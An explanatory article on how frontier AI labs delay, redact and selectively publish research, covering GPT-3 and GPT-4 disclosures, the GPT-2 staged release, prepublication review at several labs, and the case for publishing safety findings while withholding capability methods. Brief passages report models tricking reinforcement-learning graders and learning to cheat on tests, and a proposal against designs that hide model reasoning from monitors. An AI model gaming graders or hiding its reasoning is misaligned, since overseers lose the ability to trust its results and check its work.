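# Delayed, redacted and selective publication by frontier AI labs

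## What a training recipe contains and how labs keep it from followers

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the developers whose models are among the most capable at a given time. AI researchers have long had strong norms of openness, and for years company labs followed them, publishing papers that anyone could build on. Frontier labs now withhold some results, delay others and cut details from the documents they release, though they still publish much of their safety research. Among other things, they worry about followers, developers behind the frontier that can use a leader's published or leaked knowledge to catch up. The time, money or computing power a follower saves this way is called follower uplift.

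Selective publication depends on a distinction between capability methods, which make models generally more capable or cheaper to train, and safety findings, which concern how models misbehave and how to detect or prevent it. A lab that publishes its safety findings but withholds its capability methods hopes to gain the benefits of openness without revealing its recipe, which is the capability methods, data choices and settings from which someone could reproduce a model.

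### The parts of a recipe

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient worked example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in what now looks like unusual detail.

The architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how information passes through them. GPT-3 is a Transformer, a network built around attention, which relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the tokens before it. Attention takes much more computation as texts grow longer, so OpenAI alternated ordinary dense layers with sparse ones, in which a token attends only to some of its predecessors. Knowing such details mostly saves a rival money. Exact layer counts are worth less,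 since Brown and colleagues chose them to spread the model efficiently over its chips, and cited earlier work in which the model's error hardly changed across a fairly broad range of depths and widths. It is more useful to know that sparse attention still works at 175 billion parameters, because a follower would otherwise need a large experiment to find that out.

Labs select training data from a much larger pool of text. The GPT-3 team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ended with 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw crawl, scored every document with it, and kept a document if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 exceeded one minus its score. Under this rule, which fits on one line of code, a document with score *s* is kept with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page scoring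 1 always stays, a page scoring 0.5 stays about one time in 38, and a page scoring 0 stays about one time in 512. The team then sampled more often from the sources it judged to be of higher quality. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training examples, while WebText2, a much smaller collection of web pages gathered by following links, supplied under 4% of the tokens and 22% of the examples. A follower who has the sources, the filter and the sampling weights can skip the trial runs that compare one mixture with another.

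During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights after each batch. Most of what a lab learns in this phase concerns settings. OpenAI raised GPT-3's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) over the first 375 million tokens, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion tokens. It also used bigger batches and lower learning rates for larger models. The smallest of its eight models, with 125 million parameters, used batches of 0.5 million tokens and a learning rate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, while the largest used 3.2 million and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. These figures make a rival less likely to ruin a long run, which would be expensive to repeat. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some benchmark text in GPT-3's training data, they judged retraining too expensive and reported the contamination instead.

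Compute is the total arithmetic that training takes. Brown and colleagues calculated about 3.14 × 10²³ operations by multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens, by two operations per parameter and token, and by three to cover the backward pass that works out the adjustments. A rival can use that figure to budget its own run, but it would learn more from how a lab divides its compute between experiments and the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the runs that produced released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work, including "derisking" runs that prepare for a final one. If most of the money goes on exploration, a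 competitor who learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

This is the simplest economic case for secrecy, but the estimate rests on reports of OpenAI's expenses and covers one company in one year, though Epoch AI notes that other labs also spend most of their research compute on experiments. The 90% is better read as a ceiling on what a follower with the full recipe would save. The follower would still have to produce its own synthetic data, and it would probably repeat some experiments before trusting that the answers hold on its own hardware.

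A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A follower can apply post-training methods to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so this part of a recipe helps even a company that cannot afford pretraining.

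In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks set in an environment. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings in which they take effect, and a task adds an instruction and a grader. In a typical coding case, the environment is a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people at frontier labs, smaller labs and environment start-ups for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that these people most wanted graders that a model cannot trick into giving a high score for work it has not done. Graders rarely reach that standard at the first attempt, and the main bottleneck is making many tasks without lowering their quality. A task that the model always fails or always passes teaches it nothing, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees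 wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3% at the start, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

A rival who knew which tasks a leading lab trains on, in what order and with what graders, would know where that lab expects its next gains. The price of exclusive tasks gives a rough idea of what labs will pay for secrecy. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one, though some of that premium compensates the seller for lost customers. A rival that obtained the tasks might still struggle to use them. Another founder said that trailing labs lean towards supervised fine-tuning because large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to get working.

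### Withholding, redaction, embargo and selective publication

Labs keep such knowledge from followers in several ways. Withholding means publishing nothing about a method or result. Some labs, for example, build their reinforcement learning environments in-house, and according to Barber and Denain they do so partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Redaction means publishing a document with particular details removed, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 technical report. Under an embargo, a lab publishes only after a set delay or after it has used the result itself. Google DeepMind has reportedly imposed one on generative AI papers it considers strategic.

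Under selective publication, a lab publishes safety findings and withholds capability methods. The policy covers the lab's whole output, and the lab carries it out through other instruments such as delay and redaction. OpenAI anticipated a similar policy in its 2018 Charter, saying it expected to do less "traditional publishing" in future while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". In that passage, it gave safety and security concerns as the reason and did not mention competitors.

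Labs decide separately whether to publish a model's recipe and whether to release the model itself. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits release choices into content (what is released), timing, and distribution (who receives it), and a lab can be open on one and strict on another. OpenAI described most of GPT-3's recipe but did not release the weights. Some developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights while disclosing little about the training data. Someone with the weights can run and modify the model without knowing how to train its successor, whereas someone with only the recipe must still pay for the training run.

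Hosted access is more restrictive still, because users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. A follower can still train its own model on the answers (distillation), and the weights can leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

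### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

The change is clearest in two OpenAI documents published less than three years apart, each announcing the company's most capable language model at the time. They are easy to compare because OpenAI named the categories of information it left out of the 2023 report.

| Item | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-4 technical report, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with alternating dense and sparse attention; 96 layers, 12,288 units wide | "Transformer-based", no further detail |
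| Model size | 175 billion parameters, with seven smaller versions | No figure |
| Hardware | V100 graphics chips on a Microsoft cluster | Nothing |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | No figure |
| Dataset construction | Five sources with token counts and weights; filtering and deduplication rules | No account of how OpenAI built the dataset |
| Training method | Optimiser constants, learning-rate schedule, batch sizes | Next-token pretraining, with no settings |
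| Post-training | None; OpenAI did not fine-tune the model | A post-training alignment process, credited with better factuality and behaviour, without the details a rival would need |

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, was among the first to draw attention to the paragraph in which OpenAI explained the omissions, and *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) reproduces it. OpenAI gave two reasons for the entire list, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4. It did not say which reason applied to which item, such as the chip type or the training method, or whether either reason would have been enough alone. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was more forthcoming about competition. He told The Verge that GPT-4 had taken almost all of OpenAI a very long time to produce and that many companies wanted to do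 the same, in remarks quoted in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*.

OpenAI still published some technical findings about GPT-4. For example, it reported that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Rivals could learn from this that such forecasting is possible, but not the infrastructure or optimisation methods that made it work. OpenAI also committed to showing further technical details to additional third parties of its choosing, rather than publishing them. Those third parties would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific value.

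The 2020 GPT-3 paper did not fully disclose the model's training data. Two of the five data sources, making up 16% of the training mixture, were collections of books identified only as Books1 and Books2, and according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI never released them. Whittlestone and Ovadya had already observed in 2019 that few researchers published everything needed for a straightforward replication. Still, a well-funded follower could have used the paper to train something close to GPT-3, substituting other books. The GPT-4 report, by contrast, identified the model as a Transformer and gave its scores, but did not state its size.

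### GPT-2 and the earlier reason for holding back

OpenAI had restricted a language model before, for a different reason. When it announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), it withheld the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It also withheld the dataset and training code, but published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller model.

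OpenAI then released the model in stages, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates. The February model had 124 million parameters. In May OpenAI released a 355 million version, part of the training corpus, and sample outputs from all four sizes to help people build detectors of machine-written text. The 774 million version came out in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI used each interval to gather evidence. It monitored forums where people might plan abuse, and gave four outside institutions access for research on subjects such as extremist use and the detection of synthetic text. By November it had found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse in public forums, and it conceded that this monitoring would probably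 miss governments and other skilled groups.

This arrangement would have done very little to hinder a competitor. The paper was public from the first day, and OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, as students at two universities did within months. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could seldom find out how far replication efforts had got, and recommended that organisations build channels for sharing this information. OpenAI's contract with outside partners required them to submit a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

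Some critics doubted OpenAI's motive even then. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that the withholding was either futile or a publicity strategy. Whatever OpenAI intended, withholding the dataset and training code did make copying somewhat more laborious. But its stated concern was spammers and propagandists, and it mainly held back the finished model, for a limited period. By 2023 OpenAI also cited competition as a reason, and it withheld the recipe without setting a date for releasing it.

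Selective publication is supposed to preserve the safety benefits of publishing while keeping the training recipe from followers. Whether it works depends on how much of the safety benefit remains without the recipe, and on how much of the recipe followers can learn in other ways.

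## How labs review papers before publication

Frontier labs use prepublication review to decide which papers to publish, when, and in what form. Typically, the authors submit a draft, reviewers check it for trade secrets and other problems, and papers on certain subjects go to additional or more senior reviewers. The lab then publishes the paper, asks for cuts, delays it or rejects it. Labs disclose little about this process. Most of the available information comes from staff who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, and the evidence is much better for some labs than for others.

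| Lab | Rule or practice | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Extra review for papers on sensitive topics | Internal web pages and messages; current and former staff |
| Google, 2023 | Papers wait until their findings are in products | Two unnamed people who knew about a staff meeting |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers | Unnamed current and former scientists |
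| Meta, 2025 | Stricter review at its research division, FAIR | Six unnamed people |
| OpenAI, by 2024 | A publication review, with unknown steps | A named former manager |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capabilities research generally stays unpublished | Anthropic itself |

### Google's sensitive-topics review

In 2020, Google added a review for papers on subjects that might embarrass it or cause legal trouble, on top of its existing check for trade secrets. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (Insurance Journal, 2020), a story by two Reuters reporters, describes the change using internal documents and interviews. Three employees said the policy began in June of that year. Google declined to comment.

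The second review could begin before a paper was written. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of listed topics, including face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, China, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, self-driving cars, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. These reasons do not include competition, which is the main reason given in later accounts.

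A senior manager also intervened shortly before a paper on recommendation systems was due to appear, telling its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" and adding that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation. The authors removed all references to Google products, and the published version said that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Reviewers of another paper had its authors soften a remark about Google Translate's mistakes, according to one source. A third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the published version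 left out the draft's warning that this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

All three papers were published, and review left the main result of the third in place. The edits removed the opinions of Google's researchers about which products were at fault and which laws the models might break. None of the edits concerned a method that a rival could have copied. It is hard to tell how common such edits were, because nobody outside the company knows how many other papers the reviewers changed or how many researchers avoided the listed topics. Insurance Journal reports at least three requests to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

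Google could also block a paper's publication. Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team there with Margaret Mitchell, said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Dean complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics review. Mitchell, who still worked at Google at the time, said the company had a serious censorship problem if staff could not publish suitable work for reasons that conflicted with good peer review.

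### From products first to a six-month embargo

At a meeting in February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean told Google's research division to hold off sharing its work. He said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now publish only after it had turned the lab work into products. Dean had run the division like a university for years, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Washington Post reported his remarks that May, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces the passage.

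This kind of embargo ends when a finding reaches a product, rather than on a set date. Taken literally, it would permanently suppress a method that never made it into a product, and it is unclear how it would apply to a safety finding, which might not belong in any product. It does fit the worry about competition, because Google would already be selling something based on a method before rivals could study it. It is not public whether Google enforced the rule strictly or who decided that a finding had reached a product.

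Google merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the merged lab, DeepMind, had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the story, which reports a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often have to convince several members of staff that a paper deserves publication.

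Summaries of the story disagree about the six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives it as the longest a paper might wait, while ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* (in part, "Is even criticism of Gemini off limits?") gives it as the minimum. The wording that Slashdot reproduces has neither qualification, so a flat six months is the safer reading. It is not public who labels a paper strategic, whether the six months start when the authors finish the work or when they submit it, or whether one approver can stop a paper that the others support.

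The scientists described three kinds of paper that were hard to publish. The first revealed innovations that competitors could exploit. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the 2017 transformer paper today, which described the architecture behind today's large language models. The second kind made Gemini, Google's family of AI models, look bad beside its rivals. ZDNet Korea mentions one that found Gemini weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The third kind exposed weaknesses in other companies' models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back research on flaws in OpenAI's models and in its own. ZDNet Korea says the paper on OpenAI's models was held back for fear that people would see it as retaliation.

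Only the first kind of paper could help a follower copy Gemini. A comparison that Gemini loses would not help competitors build it, although it might help customers choose another product. The security paper was arguably a safety finding, since it concerned how a widely used model could fail. If the scientists' accounts are right, DeepMind's review did not follow the distinction between model-building methods and safety work.

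DeepMind disputed part of this. It said it handles security papers under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company a chance to act before publication, and that it has released some papers this way. That policy would explain a delay but not a paper that never appears, and the two accounts may concern different papers. DeepMind also said it still publishes hundreds of papers and contributes to major conferences, whereas insiders told the Financial Times that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible. Both could be true, because DeepMind also works on biology and other subjects that have little to do with Gemini, so its total number of papers could stay high even if it published far fewer on generative AI.

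Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so blocking a paper can harm their careers. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish ends a research career, and ITdaily reports that for some people this was a direct reason to leave. It adds that teams working on commercial Gemini products got better access to resources than research teams, so researchers may have had less to publish as well as more trouble publishing it. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former scientist who said the company now cared more about products and less about getting results out "for the general public good". These are individual complaints, mostly from people who have left, and they do not show how many researchers DeepMind lost. The effect on hiring is even less clear. A lab that blocks papers would probably have more trouble recruiting academics, but generous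 pay and computing power could make up for it.

In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI software for science, also objected. She doubted that DeepMind would still release projects as important as AlphaFold so readily. The transformer paper is a much better example than AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because the embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI and AlphaFold poses no obvious threat to Gemini.

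Staff who disagree with a refusal may also hesitate to criticize it outside the company. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned from DeepMind, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". Some current employees in Britain found the same clause in their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google dropped the lifetime part for new hires but did not change existing contracts. British law overrides such clauses when a worker reports a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety, but a paper showing that Gemini trails a competitor would be unlikely to qualify. The clause is separate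 from paper review, but it gives former staff a reason to stay anonymous when they talk about the review process.

### Meta

Meta had a reputation for openness, partly because it let anyone download its Llama models. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the company had tightened its review of work from FAIR, its fundamental AI research division. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes the account to six people familiar with the matter. It adds that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered stepping down in September, though his reasons included the appointment of another researcher as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence labs.

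heise online's *FAIR* adds that Meta wanted FAIR's scientists to put more effort into products and less into publishing, because other companies could also benefit from their results. A Meta spokesperson denied having prevented anyone from publishing. That denial addresses refusals, whereas the staff complained about an extra review, so both sides could be right. How many approvals a FAIR paper now needs, and from whom, remains undocumented.

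### OpenAI

OpenAI has a publication review, which Miles Brundage, who led its policy research, discussed in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote that he had helped write several versions of the company's policies and thought it reasonable for a company to restrict publishing to some degree. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had finished much of what he came to do, and he said it was hard to rank the three reasons. He did not describe the steps of the review.

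Brundage worked on policy, where a paper might annoy a government or a customer without revealing anything about how to train a model. The best-known later complaint also came from outside the technical teams. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Landymore notes in *Closed Book* that the claim rests on four sources and that at least two members of the economics team had left, partly in frustration. One was Tom Cunningham. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was more or less acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The head of the team reports to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who is known for political damage control. That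 reporting line makes Cunningham's complaint plausible, but it doesn't show that Lehane reads or blocks papers. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes part of a statement in which OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of studying possible disruptions as well as benefits.

Some of OpenAI's safety research stayed unpublished because it had no suitable outlet. When the company opened a blog for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), OpenAI's *Hello World* said the blog would share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches and unfinished ideas. A member of the alignment team, speaking personally, introduced the blog in a forum post, *Announcing*. The post said that much of this research was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog and had no obvious place to go, and its author hoped the new blog would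 make publishing easier. This suggests that researchers never submitted some safety results, which a count of rejected papers would miss. The blog is also a sign that OpenAI has tried to make informal publishing easier while restricting other kinds.

OpenAI also controls whom its researchers talk to, since they can spread the lab's knowledge without writing a paper. In the autumn of 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for breaking what it called "clear policies for handling sensitive information". According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an outside safety organisation. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.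 Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email, which she says she opened by mistake and reported at once.

Balesni's account shows part of how clearance works. He had written a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people who want to monitor it. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Papers go through much the same process of permission and then redaction. But the proposal was about model architecture, one of OpenAI's most closely guarded subjects, so even a careful author might struggle to explain the safety concern without hinting at what OpenAI was building. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak has since asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

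OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports security flaws it finds in other people's software. It does not cover papers. There is no public documentation of who reviews OpenAI's papers, on what grounds they can refuse publication, or whether a refusal can be appealed.

### Anthropic's three categories

Anthropic is unusual in having a written rule for research papers. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three categories.

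Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, meaning work that aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It counts work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research. Google staff, by contrast, described a similar restriction as a way to stay ahead of rivals. Anthropic says it is also careful about demonstrating capabilities. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, used it at first for safety research, and released it publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

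Alignment capabilities research develops new algorithms for training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. One of Anthropic's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment science, the third category, tests whether such training has worked and looks for its limits. It includes interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities research to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which attacks them.

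Anthropic attaches a publication rule only to capabilities research. In the same document, it says it has focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research, which can include training methods. One example from its *Alignment Science Blog* is inoculation prompting, which deals with models that learn to cheat on tests. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, using prompts that asked for cheating, and the model did not pick up the habit. A rival could probably use this method too, since AI developers often struggle with models that trick their graders.

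The 2023 text gives a set of categories and one default, but Anthropic does not say there who assigns a paper to a category, whether the authors can object, or how often it makes exceptions to the default, which applies only "generally". A more recent rule on sharing information is consistent with the default. When Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff of the safety organisation METR access much like its own employees', it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

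### Sorting a borderline paper

A paper can fit more than one category. Suppose a team at Anthropic finds a way to train a model with 30% less computing power, and the resulting model also makes fewer false claims. The paper would fall under capabilities, where Anthropic explicitly lists efficiency research. It would also fall under alignment capabilities, because the method makes a model more honest. The experiments that measured honesty would count as alignment science.

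Anthropic expected some overlap between categories, and said that part of its honesty research falls on the border between alignment science and alignment capabilities. That distinction has little effect on publication, since Anthropic publishes both kinds of work. Classification matters much more for the hypothetical paper, because Anthropic would normally keep it private if it counted as capabilities research.

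The wording of the 2023 text supports either answer. It describes capabilities research as "aimed at" general improvement, which suggests that reviewers should look at the team's purpose. If the team set out to reduce false claims, the saving was a by-product. But Anthropic's example of efficiency research is work that "makes" models more efficient, with no mention of purpose. Its comments on RLHF favour the more permissive reading. People in AI safety have often argued about whether RLHF, which has clear commercial value, was really safety research. Anthropic said it was, partly because later alignment work depended on it. But RLHF was already public when Anthropic wrote this, so calling it safety research did not disclose a new method, as publishing one that cuts training costs by nearly a third would.

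Reviewers might avoid the choice by splitting the paper, if the two benefits have separate causes. If the saving comes from a better way of scheduling the computation, and the honesty from a reward for admitting ignorance, Anthropic could publish the reward and its test results and leave out the schedule. Other labs could then reproduce the safety result with the usual amount of computation. But perhaps the reward produces both benefits, because a model that admits ignorance wastes less of its training on lucky guesses. Any description detailed enough for others to check the honesty result would then also give them the saving. Anthropic could publish only the measurements, but outsiders would then learn that such a model exists without learning how to make one.

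The remaining options are to publish everything or nothing, and neither clearly breaks the rule. Whoever reviews the paper would have to decide, and the people who know the work best would have a stake in the outcome. The authors would probably want credit for an alignment result, while colleagues responsible for the next model might prefer to call it an efficiency method and withhold it to keep the advantage.

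## The case for publishing safety findings and withholding capability methods

A reviewer who sorts papers into capability methods and safety findings needs a reason to treat them differently. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have given parts of that reason since 2016, often in a sentence or two. The argument below combines those parts.

Advanced AI could do enormous harm if developers build it in a hurry, and they hurry when rivals are close behind. Publishing a better training method helps anyone with enough computing power, including companies that take no precautions, so it brings dangerous systems nearer and leaves careful developers less time to prepare. But a lab has no reason to regret a rival copying its method for catching a model that deceives users. A responsible lab should therefore publish its safety findings, keep its capability methods to itself, and use the time it gains to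 make its models safe.

The argument has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Publishing a capability method speeds up every developer, careful or careless. | Whether open methods help safety researchers as much as they help a careless rival |
| 2. Publishing a safety finding helps every developer make its models safer. | Whether some findings help people defeat safeguards, and whether outsiders can check a finding once the lab has removed details |
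| 3. Reviewers can usually tell the two apart, and can publish a finding without giving away a method. | Whether alignment results make sense without the training methods behind them |
| 4. Withholding a method keeps it from followers for long enough to matter. | How methods reach followers anyway, and how quickly followers catch up |
| 5. Developers use the extra time to make their models safer. | Whether a longer lead makes a lab more careful |

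Premises 2 and 3 are enough to justify publishing safety findings. The case for withholding capability methods also needs premises 1, 4 and 5, and it fails if any of them is false. If followers get hold of the methods anyway, or if the leading lab uses its lead to build a more capable model, secrecy harms science without improving safety. Someone can therefore want labs to publish more safety research and still object to their withholding capability methods.

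The argument does not depend on the lab's motives. A company that withheld a method only to protect its sales would slow its followers by the same amount. Motives matter more when safety and profit conflict, for instance when publishing a safety finding would embarrass the company.

### The 2016 email and the Charter

On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, about interviews in which Musk and his colleagues had praised open-source AI. Hassabis said that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world less safe, and he linked to the blog post *Should AI Be Open?*. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of *Musk v. Altman*.

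Ilya Sutskever explained to Musk that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that people have little time to react. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

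After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this line as evidence that he had never expected it to open-source its most advanced systems. The main text of its post ends the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's early openness was therefore partly a way to hire people. The email also weakens the suspicion that OpenAI invented its safety reason in 2023 to cover a commercial decision, because it dates from 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. However, it was a private message between founders, and it contains premise 1 but does not mention publishing safety research.

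In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to do less traditional publishing. It also promised to do the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and to get the whole AI community to adopt that research. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It did not explain how publishing a paper could cause harm.

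In the Charter, OpenAI also gave a reason to want more time. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was therefore willing, on paper, to share its knowledge with a careful rival. A published paper reaches careful and careless developers alike, so a lab that wants to help only the careful ones has to share its methods privately.

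In a later statement of principles, OpenAI also says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the statement emphasizes prosperity and the economic benefits of AI more than the Charter did.

### What Sutskever said in 2023

When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, Sutskever said of its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, The Verge, March 2023). He added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding them, but that this would change once models became so powerful that people could easily do great harm with them.

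Sutskever said much the same in a talk that April, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He argued that open-sourcing is good while models are weak, because it stops a few companies from concentrating power, but becomes irresponsible beyond some level of capability. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research lab on request, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that capability was not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason, and that the field was in its "competitive phase".

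This argument is about misuse, whereas the 2016 email was about an unsafe AI that nobody could control. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the finished model, and few such people could afford to train their own from published methods. Sutskever's example is therefore a good reason not to release the weights of a very capable model, but a weaker reason not to publish a learning-rate schedule. He did not make this distinction. He told Vincent that training data "is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

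Sutskever also conceded that there was "merit" in his critics' idea that open models help people develop safeguards, because more people would study them. He pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for this purpose. That fits premise 2, though it leaves OpenAI to choose who studies its models.

Sutskever expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also favoured publishing more of OpenAI's research. Altman's remark shows that people still disagreed even within the AI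 industry, though it does not show that Sutskever was wrong about the danger.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic withholds capabilities research to avoid speeding up AI progress. In its 2023 document, the company said it expected that rapid progress would disrupt society and might set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they cannot trust. It wanted to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which means speeding it up more than other work. Publishing safety findings while withholding capability methods is an obvious way to do that.

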